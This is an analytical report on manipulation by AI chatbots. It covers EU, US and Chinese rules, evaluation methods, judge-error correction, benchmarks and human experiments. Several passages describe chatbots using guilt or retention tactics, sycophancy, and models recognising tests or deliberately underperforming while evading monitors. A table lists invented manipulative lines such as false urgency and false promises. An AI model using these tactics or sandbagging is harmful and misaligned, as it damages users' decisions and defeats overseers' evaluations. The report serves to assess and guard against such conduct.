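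| Impaired decision, (a) only | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Guilt makes it hard for the widower to weigh another hour of chat against his sleep |
| Material distortion, (a) and (b) | The system aims to change behaviour substantially, or has that effect | Users stay much longer than they do after a neutral farewell |
| Significant harm, (a) and (b) | The changed behaviour causes serious harm or is reasonably likely to | Months of lost sleep and company might qualify, but one extra minute would not |
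| Vulnerability, (b) only | The system exploits age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The girl's age counts, and the widower's may |

The *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these elements, but they do not bind courts.

Subliminal techniques are the easiest to recognise and probably the least relevant to a text chatbot. The Commission's examples include flashing images too quickly to notice, masking messages with other sounds, and altering a user's sense of time. The app's pretended fear fits better under manipulative techniques, which typically exploit psychological weaknesses or cognitive biases. The ban can apply even if the widower knows what the app is doing, because it also protects people who notice an influence but cannot resist it. The law is broader here than the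 philosophical account of manipulation as hidden influence.

According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques can apply even if no person intended to manipulate anyone. A system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban, provided the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. An assessor therefore doesn't need evidence that the company meant to manipulate users, but does need to know what it tested before release and what it did about the results.

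The Commission draws on EU consumer law to interpret distortion. An assessor need only show that a technique is likely to distort behaviour, not that it already has. The usual benchmark is the average person in the affected group, but if a system tailors its manipulation, an authority may consider the effect on one individual. Randomised experiments on users' goodbyes, like those of De Freitas and colleagues, provide relevant evidence. However, the longest average delay they found before users left was about a minute and a half, and the Commission requires a substantial effect.

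### How much harm is enough

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission lists several considerations, including how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. It accepts that psychological harm may build up slowly and be hard to see at first.

Two of its examples concern companion apps. One illustrates the kind of harm the ban covers, with an app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The other describes an app that falls outside the ban, which uses human-like features to be more engaging but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps might look similar in a short test, and the month-long trials of chatbots have not settled which description fits most products.

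The assessor must also connect the harm to the technique. According to the Commission, a provider is not responsible for distress caused by events in a user's life that it could not have foreseen. The widower slept badly after his wife died, and he might have done so without the app. A randomised trial can estimate how often the app's replies disturb users' sleep, but it cannot show whether they disturbed his.

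Article 5(1)(b) makes the girl's case easier to establish. An assessor does not have to show that the app impaired her ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that children are less able to protect themselves. The Commission considers children particularly prone to forming attachments to AI systems and recommends a precautionary approach when the risk is uncertain. One of its examples is a system whose simulated emotions foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they use it.

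The widower's loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this second ban, since anyone can be lonely. His age may count if the app exploits age-related limitations, such as reduced cognitive capacity. Otherwise an assessor has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which can cover the exploitation of loneliness but requires evidence of an impaired decision.

### Lawful persuasion and harmless manipulation

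The first ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open influence that may appeal to emotion as well as reason, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to decide. Personalised advertising is not banned in itself. A company may analyse customers' emotions to improve its service if they know about it, but secretly detecting a weak moment to offer them a higher price is manipulation.

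The saver's chatbot, which recommends a fund without mentioning its annual charge, would not meet this description. If she lived in the EU, the main difficulty would be showing significant harm. The charge would cost her about £5,100 over ten years, and an authority would have to decide whether that was significant for someone in her position. EU consumer law does not require significant harm. It can apply if a misleading omission is likely to lead an average consumer to buy something she would not otherwise buy.

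The biggest difference between the law and most philosophical accounts is that the law requires harm. The Commission says the ban would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. A philosopher who defines manipulation as hidden influence would still call the chatbot manipulative, and many would see a reason to prefer an honest method. The chatbot that shames the saver out of a cryptocurrency scheme would probably fall outside the ban too.

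In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the AI Act punishes process harm only if serious outcome harm follows or is likely to. An assessor who finds no breach of Article 5 therefore hasn't ruled out that a chatbot interferes with its users' reasoning. The Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly, and lawmakers have good reason to be cautious when fines are this high.

The Commission sometimes distinguishes manipulation from persuasion partly by who benefits. It says manipulation often serves the manipulator at the target's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. This is a poor guide to individual cases, because a salesman can give honest reasons for a purchase that mainly benefits him.

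### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which kept both existing bans and added new ones on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

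The new bans require a different kind of proof. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to produce it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An assessor can investigate much of this by testing the system and its safeguards, without tracing how an output changed anyone's decision. Lawmakers could write the rule this way because they regard the material itself as abusive, whereas a guilt appeal may do harm only in some conversations.

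The amendments also changed who enforces the rules. The European Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It is also solely responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for many other systems. ChatGPT therefore falls to the AI Office, while a small companion app running on another company's model would normally fall to a national authority. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

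The AI Act allows developers to research and test manipulative features in the laboratory before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company cannot avoid the ban by calling a public launch an experiment.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to evaluate

The AI Act also requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks from highly capable models that could spread widely and affect the EU market or society as a whole. A company can meet these duties by signing the EU's code for GPAI, whose chapter on these risks is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

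Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across a large population or among people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

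A covert election campaign run through thousands of chatbot conversations would fit this definition well. The widower's late nights would fit only if the same thing were happening to a great many people. The assessment can still cover emotional reliance, because signatories must also consider risks to public mental health when they list other systemic risks from their models.

For manipulation, a signatory has to:

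1. Describe scenarios in which the harm might occur.
2. Evaluate the model's capabilities, its propensities and, where appropriate, its effects.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the results with risk tiers set in advance, allowing a margin for error.
5. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

The Code leaves the choice of methods open. Possible evaluations include sets of questions, simulations, experiments with people, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Testers must work as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a capable person trying to misuse it would. They must also guard against a model that recognises a test and performs below its ability. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal shows little about how persuasive the model could be without those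 safeguards.

Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. That is enough time to simulate many conversations but too short for a month-long study of attachment.

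The Code sets no numerical limit on how persuasive a model may be. Each company defines its own tiers, which must be measurable, be based at least partly on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must then justify its judgement to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore get the same result and reach different conclusions about release.

Signatories must also monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's mental health. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could supplement testing before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

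### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025.

| | California | New York | China's December 2025 draft |
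|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally |
| Telling users it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | Prominently, with further reminders if a user seems dependent |
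| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No specific duty | Reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Suicide and self-harm | Published procedure and referral to crisis services | Procedure to detect risk and refer users to crisis services | A human takes over if a user states an intention to act |
| Dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | Providers assess it and intervene, and may not make it a design goal |

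An assessor can check most of the American duties without proving that anyone suffered harm. She can continue a conversation for more than three hours and see whether the reminder appears, or send messages that mention suicide in various ways and count how often the chatbot refers her to a crisis service. These tests are much simpler than establishing a breach of Article 5, but an app could pass them all and still make users feel guilty whenever they say goodbye.

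An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that clause, which dealt more directly with conditioning than any other part of the bill, before passing it.

New York's definition might reach beyond apps sold as companions. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The saver's general chatbot does all of these when it asks about her divorce and her sleep. The company could reply that it designed the chatbot to be useful, not to simulate a relationship.

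The Chinese draft deals most directly with attachment. It would forbid companies to stop users of emotional companionship services from leaving. This ban could cover some of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, whether or not those replies caused harm. The draft's duty to assess dependence would be harder to carry out, because a company's transcripts may not show what a user has given up.

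California's law lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, while New York's lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day. State officials can also sue under older laws. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, partly under the state's consumer protection act. The suit tests whether a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices already covers how a company designs a companion chatbot.

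## Testing a model's behaviour with prompts and simulated users

The EU's Code of Practice lets each company choose how to evaluate its models for manipulation. The cheapest way is to send a model many messages and count how many of its replies show a particular behaviour, which measures the model's propensity to manipulate. The test needs no volunteers, so a developer can run it overnight on every new version, but it cannot show whether the model's attempts at manipulation would work on people.

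### One test from start to finish

To test whether the saver's chatbot uses her personal troubles to push her towards the fund, an assessor first has to define that behaviour precisely enough for two people to label the same reply the same way. "After the year you've had, you can't afford to sit still" should count. "You said the divorce will be final in March, so you may need cash then" should not, because the date affects how long she can leave the money invested, so the definition can't simply cover every mention of the divorce.

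The assessor then writes scenarios for perhaps 200 savers of different ages and means. Each saver has confided a worry and is hesitating about the fund. The assessor also writes a version of each scenario in which the saver confides nothing. Comparing the two versions will show whether the chatbot presses troubled savers harder.

The simplest test sends each scenario as a single message and collects one reply. This would miss a chatbot that starts to pressure someone only when they hesitate for the third time. For longer conversations, the assessor uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side. Its instructions describe the saver's situation, what she wants and how she writes. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps this way by having GPT-4o say goodbye to the apps. A simulated user costs little and can't be harmed, but it may be more patient and articulate than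 a tired person, and so may never trigger the replies that person would get.

Running two versions of 200 scenarios ten times each produces 4,000 replies. Most teams can't have people read that many after every update, so they use a model judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs against written criteria. The assessor gives the judge the definition, some examples and the conversation, and asks for a brief explanation followed by yes or no. People then label a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of manipulative replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless replies it passes.

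Finally, the assessor reports a rate and states whether it is a share of replies, conversations or something else. If each conversation has ten replies and 1 per cent of all replies are manipulative, the problem could affect anywhere from one conversation in a hundred to one in ten, depending on how the manipulative replies are distributed.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge flags 10 per cent of replies, and its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its specificity 95 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the raw figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

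true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7 per cent. Out of 1,000 replies, about 67 are manipulative, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 933 harmless ones, so nearly half of the 100 flagged replies are false alarms.

This judge overstates the problem when the true rate is below 20 per cent and understates it when the rate is higher. Its errors also distort comparisons between models. If it flags 10 per cent of one model's replies and 6 per cent of another's, the second model's rate looks 40 per cent lower. The corrected rates are 6.7 and 1.3 per cent, so the second model's rate is 80 per cent lower.

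The corrected figure is uncertain because people have checked the judge on only a limited sample. Suppose they labelled 100 manipulative and 100 harmless replies, and the test covered 1,000 replies. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to about 12 per cent. Labelling 1,000 harmless replies instead of 100 narrows it to between about 4 and 10 per cent. Labelling more manipulative replies would help much less, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the judge wrongly flags harmless ones.

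The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55 per cent, a one-point change in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in AI agents that carry out transactions. If a judge catches a fifth of all bad replies, raises no false alarms and flags 10 per cent of replies, then 50 per cent of replies are bad. If it flags nothing, the assessor still can't conclude that the model is safe, because its faults may all be kinds the judge misses.

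The correction also assumes that the judge's error rate is the same on the new model's replies as on the labelled sample. If people checked the judge only on replies with blunt pressure, it may miss subtler pressure from a newer model. The assessor can guard against this by having people label some of the new model's replies too.

### What public benchmarks capture

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules for comparing models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for "dark patterns", a web design term for features that steer users against their own intentions. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tests for human-like behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond to people who treat them as companions.

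| | DarkBench | Ibrahim and colleagues | INTIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 660 single prompts | 960 five-turn conversations per model | 368 single prompts |
| Behaviours | 6 dark patterns | 14 human-like behaviours | 4 that encourage companionship, 4 that set boundaries |
| Models tested | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Model judges | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Main result | Dark patterns in 48% of replies | Most behaviours usually appeared only after the first turn | Encouragement was more common than boundary-setting |

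The DarkBench average of 48 per cent combines very different patterns. The next table shows the rate for each pattern, and how well the three judges agreed with human annotators on a sample of 1,680 conversations. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Pattern | A typical prompt | Average rate | Judges' agreement with people (kappa) |
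|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (changing the meaning) | Asks for a grammar correction to a stated opinion | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Asks for friendship after a bad day | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Asks for an essay praising starvation diets | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Seeming human | Asks whether the model is an empathetic person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Asks which chatbot is best | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
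| Sycophancy | Invites agreement that the Earth is flat | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

An essay praising starvation diets may mislead its readers, but writing it doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it. In the friendship prompts, the user says she could use a friend, and the judges count any attempt to foster a sense of friendship that might lead to more use, so a kind reply could easily qualify. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' three-part definition, the reply would be manipulative only if it also either misled her or exploited a bias, and was likely to damage her decision-making.

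The judges were least reliable on sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 89 per cent of replies but flagged only 35 per cent of those that people had marked as sycophantic. Judging by the agreement figures, people marked only about 8 per cent of replies as sycophantic, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 92 per cent of the time. An assessor should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity separately.

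Later scores look much better. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 newer and older models with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. On average, dark patterns appeared in 28 per cent of replies in Chinese and 29 per cent in English. Claude Opus 4 did best, at 12 per cent in English with its reasoning mode on, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B did worst, at 44 per cent. User retention remained very common, at 72 per cent in Chinese and 75 per cent in English.

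The drop from 48 to 29 per cent is not good evidence that models improved. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, scored 61 per cent on DarkBench and 30 per cent on the English part of DarkBench+. Most of that difference must come from the tests, which use different prompts, categories and judges. Liu and colleagues also left out replies that refused on safety grounds. If a model refuses 40 prompts out of 100 and shows a dark pattern on 12 of the rest, its rate is 20 per cent without the refusals and 12 per cent with them.

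Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best evidence for using longer conversations. They wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight situations, from planning a trip to seeking comfort from a friend. Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user for five turns. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange, so a test with single prompts would have missed them. Human-like behaviour was most common in the conversations about friendship and life coaching. It also tended to persist from one reply to the next, so the 4,800 replies from 960 conversations provide less evidence than 4,800 independent replies would.

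They also checked their tools more thoroughly than most. Each of three judges rated every reply three times, and a behaviour counted only if two judges found it. For most behaviours, more than 85 per cent of the judges' positive labels were correct, though that figure doesn't measure how many instances they missed. Crowdworkers rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the chatbots it talked to 3.47. Those ratings don't prove that the simulated user reacts as real users would. However, the ranking of the broad types of behaviour held with other simulated users, and a separate experiment with 1,101 people linked the behaviours to how human a chatbot seemed.

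None of this settles how much human-like behaviour is too much. Ibrahim and colleagues advise against treating it all as equally risky, since saying "I" is fairly harmless but claiming an attachment to the user may not be.

INTIMA comes closest to testing for emotional reliance. Kaffee and colleagues took their categories from 53 Reddit posts about AI companions, then had language models write prompts, such as one telling the chatbot that it is the only one who understands the user. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship. But when users disclosed loneliness or distress, it set about as few boundaries as Gemma 3, and fewer than OpenAI's o3-mini. Averaging each model's results across all the prompts would have hidden this difference.

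These labels also need careful interpretation, because telling an anxious person that it is fine not to be fine counts as emotional validation, yet many counsellors would say the same. Longer replies were also more likely to receive any label because they contained more text. The original study relied on one judge and one reply per prompt. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used a panel of three judges to apply the same measures to new conversations, and all three gave different labels in only about 1.6 per cent of cases. But judges can agree with one another and still make the same mistakes, so their agreement with people is better evidence.

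### OpenAI's emotional reliance scores

OpenAI first published scores for emotional reliance in October 2025, six months after the flattering GPT-4o update, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The score is the share of replies that a model judge labels as complying with OpenAI's policy against encouraging unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507, and the version that replaced it in October scored 0.976.

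Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the same two models scores of 0.688 and 0.986. The August model's failure rate had fallen from 49 to 31 per cent without any change to the model. OpenAI had warned that the test might evolve, so readers can safely compare only scores from the same card.

The way OpenAI chose the cases also exaggerates progress. It built the test around conversations in which its existing models had responded badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. A new model that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would have scored better.

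Those early test conversations were typically very long, and OpenAI had filled the earlier turns with bad replies from past models. The judge graded only the final reply, so the test measures whether a model can recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong, not whether it would have led the conversation there itself.

By August 2026, OpenAI had added tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). The simulated users are realistic but try to draw out bad replies, and the judge grades every reply. If the model tells a user in the fourth turn that she needs nobody else and takes it back in the tenth, the earlier reply now counts against it. OpenAI also has a separate test for users under 18, which uses difficult examples derived from real use.

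| Model | Simulated users | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.965 | 0.927 |

Sol's failure rate with simulated users was 3.9 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the June model it replaced. OpenAI nonetheless describes the two as largely comparable, and reports a statistically significant decline only on self-harm. If every reply were independent, a gap this size would be significant with about 240 replies per model. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it may still be due to chance because replies within one conversation are not independent.

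The scores also don't show how many conversations contained a failure. If Sol's failures were spread at random, about 55 per cent of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one, compared with about 20 per cent for the June model. If the failures were all in a few conversations, the share could be as low as 3.9 per cent for Sol and 1.1 per cent for the June model.

On the under-18 test, Sol failed in about 8 per cent of cases (a score of 0.921), which was not significantly different from the GPT-5.5 versions. The standards are stricter for teenagers. The model should not play a romantic partner or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage a troubled teenager, such as one who has told only her chatbot that she is being bullied, to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person. Because the standards differ, the gap between this score and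 the adult score of 0.961 does not show that Sol treats teenagers worse than adults.

None of these figures is a failure rate in ordinary use, as OpenAI stresses. That rate also depends on how often each kind of conversation occurs, which a test built from hard cases does not measure. Suppose one reply in 500 comes in a conversation as difficult as those in the test, and the model fails in 3.9 per cent of those replies. That would be about one failure in 12,800 replies, or 78,000 in a billion, plus any failures in easier conversations.

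OpenAI also runs the tests without the additional protections that ChatGPT has, such as break reminders for teenagers. But it uses the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the product that way.

Summaries for later models are less specific. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly to earlier models on user wellbeing overall. There were some declines in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely addressed by changing the standing instructions on its website. It also judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. In its account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic concentrates on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, which overlap with emotional reliance but don't cover it.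 A chatbot can discourage a user from self-harm and disagree with her when she is wrong, yet still suggest that nobody else understands her.

A slow decline can also go unnoticed if each new model is judged "comparable" to the last. If five releases each lower a score by one point, each drop may be too small to be statistically significant, even though the fifth model scores five points lower than the original. Developers could catch this by running the current test on an old model every time they test a new one.

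### MakeMeSay and persuasion risk

Some developers test for deliberate manipulation with MakeMeSay, a game OpenAI devised. One model, the attacker, receives a secret codeword and has 15 turns to get another model, the defender, to say it. The attacker may not use the word itself and loses if the defender guesses what the codeword is. If the codeword were "umbrella", the attacker might start a conversation about packing for a wet holiday.

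xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games, compared with 13 per cent for Grok 4. The defender was a version of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller and older model, with its reasoning switched off. xAI argues that because Grok 4.20 did badly on such a simple test of manipulation, it does not pose a significant risk from advanced persuasion.

That argument is reasonable if the game measures a basic skill that every more advanced form of persuasion requires. Losing to a weak opponent would then suggest little ability. The game does test relevant skills, since the attacker has to plan several turns ahead and hide its purpose, much as someone running a covert campaign would. The result might also help predict whether Grok could trick other companies' AI agents.

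But models, like people, can persuade without hiding a codeword. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots changed opinions mainly by supplying many factual claims to support an argument they made openly. MakeMeSay doesn't reward that skill, and the defender could say "umbrella" by accident without changing its mind about anything.

Grok 4 won only 13 per cent of its MakeMeSay games, yet it raised belief in conspiracy theories by at least 16 points in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. A low score in the game therefore does not show that a model is unpersuasive. Grok 4.20 might be less persuasive than Grok 4, but its lower score of 8 per cent is poor evidence of that. If each model had played 100 games, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

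Grok's 8 per cent win rate is also hard to interpret because xAI lists no human result for the game. If skilled human players won 5 per cent of the time against the same defender, 8 per cent would look fairly good. A high win rate would be a reason to investigate further, but a low one does not establish that a model is poor at persuading people.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would with real users. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test. In xAI's separate audit of Grok 4.20's behaviour, the model did this at a rate of 9 per cent. xAI acknowledges that the model may also recognise tests without mentioning it.

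Suppose a model manipulates 10 per cent of real users but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 9 per cent of tests, the assessor will measure a manipulation rate of 9.1 per cent. If it recognises 80 per cent, she will measure 2 per cent. Stated recognition at the level xAI found would therefore, by itself, lower the measured rate only slightly, but how often models recognise a test without stating it remains unknown.

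A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, such as MakeMeSay. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could underperform on evaluations without being detected. Astra mostly did this when instructed to, and OpenAI found it better than Sol at respecting security and safety restrictions overall. But the result means that an assessor can't rely on the model's written reasoning to tell whether it tried its best.

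A model can also look worse when it recognises that a scenario is artificial. If it takes an exaggerated scenario for fiction, it may play along with a jealous character in a way it would not with a lonely user.

Assessors can reduce these problems by writing more realistic conversations. xAI revised its audit for this reason. Assessors can also run each scenario in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, then compare the results. If the results differ, the model is responding to signs of a test, whether or not its reasoning mentions one.

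Simulated users need to be varied as well as realistic. A test whose simulated users are all sensible adults would miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which exploited only gullible users. The assessor should include vulnerable users and report the results for them separately.

### Whether these tests detect conditioning or herding

DarkBench, INTIMA and OpenAI's tests can all detect some of the praise or warmth that might reward a user. None of them measures conditioning, because conditioning depends on a pattern across replies. The saver's chatbot congratulates her on a transfer but answers flatly because she is still waiting. A judge that labels each reply separately has no reason to flag either, since the first looks friendly and the second looks neutral.

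A suitable test would compare pairs of conversations. xAI already does this for sycophancy by asking Grok the same question from users with opposite beliefs, such as one who believes aliens are real and one who doesn't. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35 per cent of pairs. To look for conditioning, an assessor could send conversations that are identical except that the saver says in one that she has made a transfer and in the other that she has decided to wait. A judge would then rate the warmth of the replies without seeing what she did. If the average is 8 out of 10 after transfers and 5 after waiting, the chatbot is rewarding transfers. The result would not show that the rewards change anyone's behaviour, since a simulated user has no savings and will not learn to enjoy the praise as a person might.

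Herding is easier to find in a single reply, but none of the main categories in these benchmarks covers it. A judge could flag every claim about what most people choose, but the assessor would still need the company's figures to check those claims. The test would also cover only what one chatbot writes. To find herding through popularity rankings or groups of agents, the assessor would have to test the whole product with and without those features.

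## Testing effects on people in controlled experiments

A developer can count how often a chatbot writes manipulative replies, but researchers have to run experiments on people to find out whether those replies change anyone's mind. These experiments cost more than tests with simulated users, take longer and raise additional ethical problems.

### Why transcripts are not enough

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared what chatbots wrote with how far people's beliefs moved. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then applied several existing detectors,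 which use a language model to look for manipulation, deception or persuasion in text.

Eight of the nine scores from these detectors had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people, and the predictions were typically off by about 20 points.

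Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still work for their intended purpose of labeling text. Those labels can help an assessor find process harm, but they can't replace measuring outcome harm.

### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured both the tactics and their effects in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a model that Google released in November 2025. They ran one experiment on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (Britain, the United States and India), with 10,101 participants in total. A British participant in the finance experiment went through these steps:

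1. She read about two invented funds, one steady and one risky, and divided an imaginary £1,000 between them.
2. She either discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges or turned over six cards with analysts' opinions. Both the model and the cards favoured one of the funds.
3. She divided the £1,000 again.
4. She could ask to discuss her plan with a financial adviser, and could invest a £1 bonus in it. She believed that the bonus would double, stay the same or halve, depending on how the plan would have performed in the past.
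5. The researchers explained what had really happened, and she took a quiz to confirm that she had understood.

In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a real proposal, such as ending tax breaks for private schools. They could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a fictitious campaign group. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

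The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. A belief was "strengthened" if someone who started on the model's side, or exactly in the middle, moved at least half the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. A belief was "flipped" if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. These thresholds make the results easy to report but discard some information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 10 to 45 does not.

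About a third of the participants read the cards. The rest talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the risky fund. For half of these people, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, which represents deliberate misuse. For the other half, they did not mention tactics and told the model not to invent information or deceive anyone. This is closer to the saver's case, in which a company might simply tell its chatbot to promote a fund.

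### The eight cues

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative tactics, which they call cues. They chose the eight from a longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cue | What the model does | What it might tell the saver |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that she has done wrong, or will do wrong by not acting | "Your parents worked hard for this money, and you're letting it sit idle." |
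| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or makes one up | "Inflation will wipe out your savings." |
| Othering and maligning | Unfairly blames or demeans a group | "Bank advisers want to keep people like you poor." |
| Doubt about her surroundings | Undermines her confidence in other people and institutions | "You can't believe anything the papers print about funds." |
| Doubt about her own perception | Makes her distrust her memory or judgement | "You told me last week that you'd decided." (She hadn't.) |
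| False promise | Offers a reward it has no means of delivering | "You'll double your money by Christmas." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes her to follow a group's norms | "Everyone your age has already moved." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage | "This offer closes tonight." |

A model judge looked for these cues in the policy conversations, the only ones on which the researchers had checked its accuracy. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when the tested model had only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

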